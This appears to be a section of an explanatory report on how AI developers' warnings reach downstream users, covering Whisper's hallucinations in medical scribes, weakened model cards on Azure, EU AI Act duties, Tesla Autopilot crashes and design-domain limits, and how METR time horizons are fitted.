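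OpenAI's warning was also stronger for customers who paid for Whisper than for those who downloaded it for free. OpenAI told Healthcare IT News that its policies for the paid online service "prohibit use in certain high-stakes decision-making contexts", while the card for the free download only recommends against use in high-risk domains. Andrea Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, names Hint Health as a medical software company that used the paid service. OpenAI acknowledges on the card that it can't restrict a released model to its intended uses.

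### How the warning changed on Azure

Microsoft offers Whisper in the model catalogue of its cloud service, Azure, with its own model cards. The table compares OpenAI's card with Microsoft's cards for *openai-whisper-large* (last updated in April 2025) and *openai-whisper-large-v3* (last updated in March 2025).

| | OpenAI's card | Azure card, Whisper large | Azure card, Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
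| High-risk domains | "We recommend against use" | "should be used with caution" | No warning |
| Invented text | Disclosed, with a possible cause | Mentions repeated text only | Not mentioned |
| Testing before deployment | Strongly recommended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The warning became weaker. "Use with caution" permits a use that OpenAI recommends against, and a developer who reads only the Azure card for the newer model would find no limitations mentioned. That card does mention that the model makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than its predecessor.

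Microsoft states on both cards that ChatGPT wrote the summary, and tells readers to review the original card before using the model. The summary of the older model also contains a mistake. OpenAI expected that the cost of transcription would not be what limits surveillance projects, but according to the Azure card, this cost "may limit the expansion of surveillance projects". Anyone comparing the two texts would have caught the reversal in minutes. The mistake suggests that the softer warning was also an accident of summarising rather than a decision by Microsoft.

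Another distributor, NVIDIA, describes its packaged version of Whisper as "ready for commercial use". NVIDIA links to OpenAI's card and adds a general disclaimer that outputs may be inaccurate. The link conveys OpenAI's warning only to readers who follow it, and a developer comparing dozens of models in a catalogue has little reason to expect OpenAI's card to contradict NVIDIA's description.

Azure's cards get one point wrong and don't pass on several others, but no public evidence connects them to a medical error. The versions with dates are from 2025, and the best-known medical company to use Whisper already knew that it makes up text.

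### How often Whisper invented text

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the main outside measurement. The researchers used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who don't. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each, 7,805 from the control group and 5,335 from people with aphasia.

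The researchers ran every clip through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. They then checked these by hand. Whisper had invented text in at least one run for 187 clips, or 1.4%. Of the 26,280 transcripts, 312, or 1.2%, contained invented text. Both figures are probably too low, because the method would miss an invention identical in both runs.

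In one clip, a speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained false names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% contained phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" or invented web links. Some transcripts fell into more than one category.

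These categories don't correspond closely to harm in a medical record. A doctor would delete "Thank you for watching!" at once, but a plausible but false illness could remain in the record for years. The 13% category is the most relevant. It covers about one in 650 transcripts, and only some of those are about health.

The researchers suspected that pauses were a cause, since a silent stretch gives the model only background noise to work from. People with aphasia were silent for 41% of the average clip, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their clips compared with 1.2%. The link held in a regression that also accounted for the number of words, aphasia, age, sex and other factors, but it was modest. The regression coefficient for the silent share was 0.951, so an increase from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by

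e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28

A rate of 1.2% would rise to about 1.5%. Longer speech also raised the odds.

The problem is far worse when nobody speaks. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on their own test set. The difference shows how much the rate depends on the choice of sounds and settings. Consultations include silences too, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest, but a product can detect and remove them before transcription.

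OpenAI improved Whisper during the study. In spring, the 187 problem clips had produced invented text in 83% of their transcripts (312 of 374). When Koenecke and colleagues reran them in December 2023, only 12 clips (6%) still did. The drop was too large to be chance, and they credit an update in late November. They also reran 250 randomly chosen clips and found one new case of invented text. A hospital reading the study today should therefore not take the study's 1.4% as the current rate. OpenAI now offers Whisper as a legacy model beside newer transcription models, according to Real Python.

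### The Associated Press investigation

Burke and Schellmann (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in an Associated Press (AP) article, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. They reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe based on Whisper. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, had built the scribe by retraining Whisper on medical language. Users included the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota and Children's Hospital Los Angeles, and Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits.

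The Koenecke study was the only systematic measurement in the AP article. The other figures were recollections of people who had used Whisper. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. An engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. As far as the article shows, none of them worked with Nabla's version, and readers can't check how they counted.

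A rate near 1% per clip can fit the anecdotes because a long recording has many chances to go wrong, just as a face search does in a large gallery. The same formula, 1 − (1 − r)^n, gives the chance of at least one invention in *n* ten-second clips, where *r* is the chance for each clip. At Whisper's spring 2023 rate of 1.2%, the chance is 99% for an hour-long meeting (360 clips) and 66% for a 15-minute consultation (90 clips). If updates or retraining cut the rate to 0.1% per clip, 9% of such consultations would still contain an invention. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that errors are independent and that long recordings behave like short clips, but a hospital manager who read "1%" as the share of faulty consultations could underestimate that share by a factor of about 60.

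Burke and Schellmann did not report any invented sentence in a Nabla note, or any patient harmed by one. They explained that medical conversations are confidential, and that nobody could compare Nabla's transcripts with the recordings because the tool erased the audio. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that erasing the audio makes it impossible to catch errors.

Schellmann also co-wrote the Koenecke study with four others, so the news story and the measurement are less independent than they look. The article disclosed that the Pulitzer Center had supported both, but it named only Koenecke and Mona Sloane as the researchers. The overlap doesn't make the measurement wrong, and others can check it using the transcripts and labels the researchers published.

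### Nabla's reply

Two days after the article appeared, Nabla (2024) wrote that it had spent three years and $5 million responding to Whisper's known limitations, and that it had trained its own Whisper-based model on 7,000 hours of hand-transcribed medical consultations.

Nabla also described several checks. A language model writes a note from the transcript, which does not go directly into the patient's record. The software then splits the note into single facts and checks each one against the transcript and the patient's other information. The doctor reviews the note soon after the visit. Professional medical scribes test each new version, and the company monitors doctors' edits for signs of invented content. Nabla said it had processed nine million visits in two years and that nobody had reported hallucination as a significant issue.

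These measures should remove many absurd inventions, which a summary would probably leave out anyway. Plausible inventions are harder to catch. If the speech model adds a sentence about a penicillin allergy, the fact-check will miss it, because it compares the note with the transcript, which contains the same error, rather than with the audio. The doctor is then the main safeguard. Nabla fairly points out that the doctor was in the room and remembers the visit, but a busy doctor may miss a small error, and an error that nobody notices won't appear in the edits or complaints that Nabla monitors.

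Nabla cited privacy in defending its deletion of audio. It said clinicians overwhelmingly thought that storing every recording would create more problems than it solved. Doctors can save the audio of a single visit if their employer allows it and the patient consents. Deleting audio by default is reasonable, and the saved visits could supply the sample for an audit.

Nabla later tested its model on the 187 clips that had caused problems for Whisper. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Raison and Humeau, who work for the company, reported that three rounds of human review found no invented text. They concluded that the model "remains immune to the specific issues observed in Whisper".

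The result is good evidence that retraining removed faults that Whisper had on those clips, but weak evidence about how often Nabla's model invents text in general, because Koenecke and colleagues had selected the clips for Whisper's failures. They had also run the same clips through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable inventions. A system that invented text in 0.5% of clips, and no more often in the ones where Whisper failed, would have about a 39% chance of inventing nothing in all 187 (0.995^187). By the earlier formula, 36% of its 15-minute consultations would still contain an invention. The clips also came from research interviews, while Nabla had trained its model for conversations between doctors and patients.

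### When an integrator could set the warning aside

Nabla argued that Whisper's weaknesses can't be used to assess Nabla's product. Nabla is right that the measured rates don't transfer, because small changes to Whisper can have large effects. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a change that cut invented text on recordings without speech by more than 80% and kept accuracy on speech about the same. Aparin and colleagues reduced the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran.

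The reduced rate of 27.3% is still high, and derived models can also inherit faults. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, and warns that "a defect in Whisper is not contained to Whisper". After retraining, OpenAI's test results no longer describe the model's performance, so the model card's advice to evaluate the model in the intended setting matters even more. The card remains a good guide to what the integrator should test.

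To justify medical use, an integrator would need results from real consultations like those its customers hold, with consent to keep the audio. The sample should include noisy rooms, long silences, strong accents and patients with speech problems. Reviewers from outside the company should compare the audio with both the transcript and the final note, then count made-up and missing content, grouped by how much harm it could do. Comparing the errors before and after the doctor's review would show how many the review catches.

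The sample has to be large because serious errors may be rare. If reviewers find no serious invention in *n* consultations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take 3,000 consultations with no serious invention. At that rate, nine million visits would produce 9,000 seriously wrong notes. The integrator would also have to repeat at least part of the test whenever it changed the speech model or the model that writes the summary.

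Neither of Nabla's two posts gives an error rate for medical consultations, although the company may have one from its tests with medical scribes. Nabla spent years working on the problem OpenAI's warning describes, so it did not simply disregard the warning. But a hospital could not tell from the published evidence whether that work had succeeded. It is not known what Nabla gave hospitals privately.

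### Measurements of scribes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since measured errors in several scribes. In the most detailed study, *One note in three* (2026), Sebastian Fox, Luke Markham and two colleagues ran 142 consultations, some of them mock, through three commercial scribes and recorded 618 error findings. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation, so there should have been 568 notes, or about 1.1 findings per note, though several findings can refer to the same mistake.

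SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of the errors. In a test scenario, a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace instead, but the scribe recorded the splint as applied. Perfect speech recognition wouldn't have prevented this, because the clinician did mention the splint. The study doesn't name the three products, so a hospital can't use it to choose between them.

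Other research has examined the summarising step on its own. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) covers 12,999 clinician-checked sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. About 44% of the hallucinations were serious, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a 25-sentence note would have a 31% chance of at least one hallucination and a 15% chance of a serious one. The work may not be independent, because one author, Pimenta, worked at Tortus AI, a London company that makes a scribe.

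An AI scribe's notes should be compared with doctors' own notes, which also contain errors. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The scribe's notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83) but higher for thoroughness (4.56, compared with 3.94). Eighteen pairs are too few to detect rare fabrications, but the scores suggest that a hospital using the scribe could get more complete notes with a few more false statements. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the false statements are.

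In larger studies, the doctors who use the tool have tended to grade its notes themselves. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of them, or 4.7%. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also used doctors' checks of their own notes. It explains that independent validation is difficult because the systems are proprietary, and reports that inventions and omissions occurred infrequently. This method probably undercounts errors, because a doctor who overlooks one while approving a note may well overlook it again while grading.

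Most of these studies evaluate the finished note, so they can't show how many errors came from speech recognition. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* calls for research on the link between speech recognition errors and errors in the note. Without that research, an integrator can't tell from a bad note whether to replace the speech model or the summariser.

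Patients as well as researchers have reported problems. Healthwatch England, which represents users of health services, found that scribes had recorded the wrong drugs and diagnoses (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device.

### Who must pass on the limits under the EU AI Act

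The EU's AI Act could close some of the gaps between OpenAI, Nabla and a hospital, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. If a scribe were high-risk, the integrator would be its provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and Article 13 would require it to write instructions for use. These would have to cover the finished product, including circumstances that could reduce its accuracy, such as long silences, so copying OpenAI's model card would not be enough. Article 26 would require the hospital to follow the integrator's instructions rather than OpenAI's card.

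Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that, under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A hospital that downloaded Whisper and built it into a system for ranking emergency patients could therefore no longer treat the system's accuracy as OpenAI's responsibility. It would have to test the system and write the instructions itself.

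The original developer must still cooperate with the new provider and share necessary information under Article 25 of the text that the EU adopted in 2024, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Lawyers could argue over whether "we recommend against" is clear enough, but the wording on Azure, "should be used with caution", almost certainly isn't.

These duties may not apply to many scribes. The Act covers medical software mainly through product-safety law, so a scribe would generally have to count as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A seller that describes its product as a note-taking aid can argue that it doesn't count as one. Whisper also does only one kind of task, so it probably isn't covered by the separate rules for general-purpose models. Even if those rules applied, its open-source licence would probably exempt OpenAI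 from the duty to give integrators documentation.

Even for high-risk systems, the duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, which took effect on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety law, including medical devices, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The EU delayed the duties partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 those bodies had published only one, on quality management. Until 2028, a hospital that wants a scribe's test results will usually have to make them a condition of the purchase.

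## Driver assistance on roads it was not designed for

Tesla builds its cars and writes both the driving software and the owner's manual, so its customers get its advice directly, unlike a hospital that buys an AI scribe and may never see the advice of the company that made the underlying speech model. In the manual, Tesla told drivers to use its Autopilot system only on roads without cross traffic. Drivers could still switch it on elsewhere, and at least four people have died in crashes on the kinds of road the manual excluded.

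An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends a driving system to operate, such as certain types of road, weather, lighting and speed. It resembles the evaluated conditions of a test result, but a manufacturer can declare a design domain without publishing any measurements taken under those conditions. Autopilot is a *Level 2* system on the scale used by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road constantly and stays ready to take over. Autopilot's cruise control keeps the car at a distance from the one ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane.

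### What the manual excluded and the software allowed

*Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists the limits on Autopilot given in Tesla's manual. Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, side roads or driveways. The manual excluded city streets, winding roads with sharp curves, and bad weather with poor visibility. But the software did not restrict Autopilot by class of road, so drivers could turn it on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

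On a 2019 Model S, the software capped Autopilot's speed at 45 mph away from highways and limited-access roads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), written by Judge Beth Bloom. The car could therefore tell these roads apart, at least roughly, but Tesla used this ability to limit Autopilot's speed on other roads rather than to block its use there.

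One sentence in the manual was also easy to misread. Tesla wrote that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Many American drivers would call any main road a highway, especially one named US Highway 441. The separate condition about cross traffic excluded that road, but drivers had to notice both passages to know this.

### The Delray Beach crash

Early on 1 March 2019, a 50-year-old man was driving his Tesla Model 3 to work along US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway and began to cross the road without fully stopping at the stop sign. The car hit the trailer at 69 mph, 14 mph above the speed limit, and went underneath it. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from video and the car's data. The distances below are calculated from the car's speed.

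| Seconds before impact | Distance to the point of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 1,245 feet | The driver turned on cruise control |
| 9.9 | 1,002 feet | The driver turned on Autosteer, which activated Autopilot |
| 7.7 | 779 feet | The car stopped detecting any force on the steering wheel |
| About 4 | About 400 feet | Another car passed in front of the truck, which then began to cross |

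Autopilot checked that the driver was engaged by measuring force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a warning after 60 seconds at 25 mph or 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 69 mph the delay was about 25 seconds, so the first warning was due about 17 seconds after the crash. Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds before the crash, so the warning would have come too late even if the driver had let go of the wheel immediately.

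The car's collision warning and emergency braking did not activate either. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed them to handle crossing traffic or prevent crashes at high speeds. Yet this road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles where traffic could cross. At 69 mph, the car would have passed one about every eight seconds.

The driver had researched Teslas for several years before buying one, and he took this road to work every day. His wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. It is unclear from the NTSB's account whether he had read the manual, so he may have misread the limit, disregarded it or never seen it.

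The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on automation". It said Tesla contributed by designing Autopilot in a way that let the driver disengage from driving, and by failing to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, for having no way to check that carmakers built in such restrictions. These findings do not assign legal blame.

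The NTSB had investigated a similar crash in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in cross traffic near Williston, Florida. The board then recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five gave replies that the board considered acceptable. Tesla never formally replied, but during the investigation of a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, it told the board that design-domain limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where to use them. It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

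Under SAE's standard, as Tesla said, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use the system, but this does not make the system better at handling junctions. Tesla's statement about undivided roads also seems to conflict with its own manual. When Autopilot switched on normally on such a road, a driver could reasonably conclude that Tesla permitted its use there.

NHTSA declined to develop a method for checking the restrictions and said it would act if it found a trend of safety defects. NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) again listed driver monitoring and design-domain limits among the board's main safety concerns.

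### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA investigated Autopilot in about two million Teslas and closed the case in April 2024. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) summarises the agency's review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident before the car left the road.

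The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. All 13 were frontal collisions. In one, which closely resembled the crashes at Williston and Delray Beach, a Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. The slippery-road crashes also happened in conditions Tesla advised against, so a limit based only on road type would not have prevented all use outside the design domain.

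NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long drivers had to react. For 109 frontal collisions, investigators could measure when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them (54%), the hazard would have been visible at least five seconds before impact, and in 19, more than ten seconds before. Separately, investigators determined how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of those, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

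The two counts cover overlapping sets of crashes, so the 82% does not apply directly to the 59 drivers with five seconds or more. If both sets came from the 143 frontal collisions that NHTSA studied in detail, at least 51 of those 59 drivers were also among the 135. At most 25 of the 135 braked earlier than the last second, so at least 26 drivers with five seconds or more braked only in the last second or not at all. The true number is probably closer to 48, which is 82% of 59.

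These figures do not show how often Autopilot users stop paying attention, because drivers who reacted in time mostly avoided crashing and so are not in the data. NHTSA also could not establish Autopilot's crash rate, because Tesla's cars mainly reported crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Tesla's own published crash rates usually count the same kind of crash.

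### The gap between expectations and abilities

NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It attributed the gap to Autopilot's design. The system was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving, which encouraged confidence, but it required little evidence that the driver was watching. Some drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's requirements for engagement. Force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes owners who tricked the sensor by wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel.

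Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. It resisted when they tried to adjust the steering, and if they persisted, Autosteer switched off. The systems NHTSA tested from other companies paused when the driver steered, then resumed by themselves. In a Tesla, cruise control could stay on after Autosteer had stopped, so a driver might think the car was still steering itself. NHTSA studied 55 apparent cases of this in detail, and in 43 the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

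In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars equipped with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and changed the software to make the warnings more effective and the system's status clearer. According to Bloom's order, Tesla still did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, and told Tesla of 20 crashes since the change, 14 of them front-end collisions or accidental disengagements. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the recall reduced the risk without knowing how many miles people drove on Autopilot before and after it.

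### A name that contradicts the manual

NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" could add to the problem. It wrote that the word suggests drivers are not in control and "may lead drivers to believe" that the system can do more than it can. Other carmakers generally used more cautious words such as "assist" or "team". Bloom's order describes NHTSA's comment as a finding that the name "is itself misleading", which is stronger than what NHTSA wrote.

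Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, also made claims that conflicted with the manual. In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, Musk said that Tesla's radar would let a car brake for anything dense in its path, even a truck crossing the road. After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla told the NTSB that the car's emergency braking was not designed for crossing traffic. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

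There is less direct evidence of what drivers believed. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Bloom called this a significant number, though 93% did not make that mistake. Mary Cummings, an expert witness against Tesla, conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users. But the survey's finding covers only the most extreme misunderstanding, since a driver who knows that the car isn't self-driving can still expect it to brake for a parked vehicle.

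In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising. An administrative law judge agreed two years later and said the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as reported in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name, and by February 2026 Tesla had dropped it from its marketing in California.

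Tesla has nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the DMV presented no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused. Tesla says its manuals and marketing repeatedly state that drivers must supervise the car, and that nobody can buy or use the features without encountering these warnings. No outcome has been reported.

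Tesla's argument is a reasonable response to the claim that customers thought they could ignore the road entirely. It is less convincing against the narrower claim that they believed the car would brake in an emergency, because a driver can accept the duty to supervise and still overestimate how much the car will help. The DMV's ruling concerned advertising and is not evidence that the name caused any particular crash.

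Customers have brought their own claims over Tesla's promises about self-driving. In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers pursue such claims as class actions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

### The Benavides verdict

The most detailed record of a driver's encounters with Tesla's warnings comes from a crash eight weeks after the one at Delray Beach. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator to exceed the 45 mph cap and was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring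 Dillon Angulo. The Model S had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake.

McGee testified that he had never looked at the manual, which was available on the car's touchscreen. But he had received many warnings. Whenever he turned on Autosteer, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On his last trip, he had one strikeout and five audible warnings before the crash.

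He therefore disregarded the instruction to keep watching the road, but he did not know about the limit on which roads to use. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that he had to look out for stop signs himself. Yet he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. He testified that he would probably have expected this even after reading the manual's warnings. If so, a more prominent manual alone would not have corrected his mistake.

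Before the trial, Tesla denied nearly all the allegations and said it expected drivers to follow the warnings in the car and the manual, according to Fortune (2025). Bloom found that the manual's warnings appeared to be "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", but left it to the jury to decide whether Tesla had made them too hard to find. She regarded the on-screen messages as instructions rather than adequate warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death.

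In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that the main claims about Autopilot's design concerned its use outside its design domain and its weak checks on drivers' attention, and infers that the jury agreed with them. If McGee had sued with the same division of fault, he would usually have recovered nothing, because most states bar claims by anyone who bears most of the blame. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

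Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

Business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that everyone knows it is dangerous to speed through a stop sign while looking for a phone, and that people would ignore longer warnings. They also say that neither limits on where driver assistance could be used nor cameras watching the driver were customary in 2019, and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. In their view, the verdict punishes Tesla for offering driver assistance at all, since a car without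 it would not have needed these safeguards.

Bloom considered the relevant danger to be relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. That danger was much less obvious than the need to watch the road, which McGee did not have to be warned about. The argument from custom is also weaker for limits on where Autopilot can be used than for the other features, because the NTSB had recommended such limits after the 2016 crash and McGee's car already adjusted its speed to the type of road.

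### Warnings, monitoring and technical limits

A written limit works only if drivers read it, remember it and apply it on every journey. Driver monitoring can detect inattention as it happens, and a technical limit prevents the system from starting outside its design domain. The table compares how these safeguards worked, or might have worked, in the two 2019 crashes.

| Safeguard | Delray Beach | Key Largo |
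|---|---|---|
| Limit in the manual | The driver used Autopilot despite it, for unknown reasons | The driver had not read it |
| Steering-wheel monitoring | The first warning was not due until after the crash | The driver had received 23 strikeouts and kept using Autopilot |
| Limit by type of road | It would have kept Autopilot off | It would have kept Autopilot off, but the driver could still have sped and dropped his phone |

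At Delray Beach, a technical limit would probably have helped, because the NTSB attributed the driver's inattention to overreliance on Autopilot. The benefit is less certain at Key Largo. The experts who testified against Tesla conceded that turning Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have been distracted in any car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that McGee would have paid more attention had he not been relying on the car, which is plausible but impossible to test for one driver.

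Better monitoring might have stopped McGee earlier. Cummings thought the stricter rules introduced with the 2023 recall would probably have suspended his access to Autopilot before the day of the crash. According to the business groups, McGee kept one hand on the wheel while he searched for the phone, so a steering sensor could have treated him as engaged, while a camera would have shown that he was looking at the floor.

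Technical limits also have drawbacks. A driver who uses the system responsibly would lose its help on ordinary roads, and a map error could switch it off where it should work or leave it on where it should not. A map also wouldn't show that the road is wet, and slippery conditions accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes in NHTSA's analysis. Limiting the system by map wouldn't prevent a collision with a stopped fire engine on a limited-access highway either, because that road is inside the design domain. The car would need to detect poor grip in the first case and an inattentive driver in the second.

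Limiting where drivers could use the system would, however, have directly addressed the cross-traffic problem that the NTSB identified after Williston. Tesla relied on each driver to follow a written warning, much as police departments rely on each detective to treat a face match as only a lead. In 2020 the NTSB wrote that Level 2 systems could already check whether a car's location and road type were within their design domain, so Tesla could have enforced this part of its manual in software.

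## Two headline figures for language models that are easy to misread

Like the name Autopilot, the names of two widely quoted figures for language models can mislead. A *time horizon* of 27 hours does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours, and a *hallucination rate* of 59% does not mean that 59 of every 100 answers are false. The organisations that publish these figures define them correctly.

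### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects the model to a *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and steps, and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

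P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon from the same curve.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points give a *b* of about 0.81 and determine the rest of the curve.

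| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The first row is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curve's shape is an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. In this fit, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

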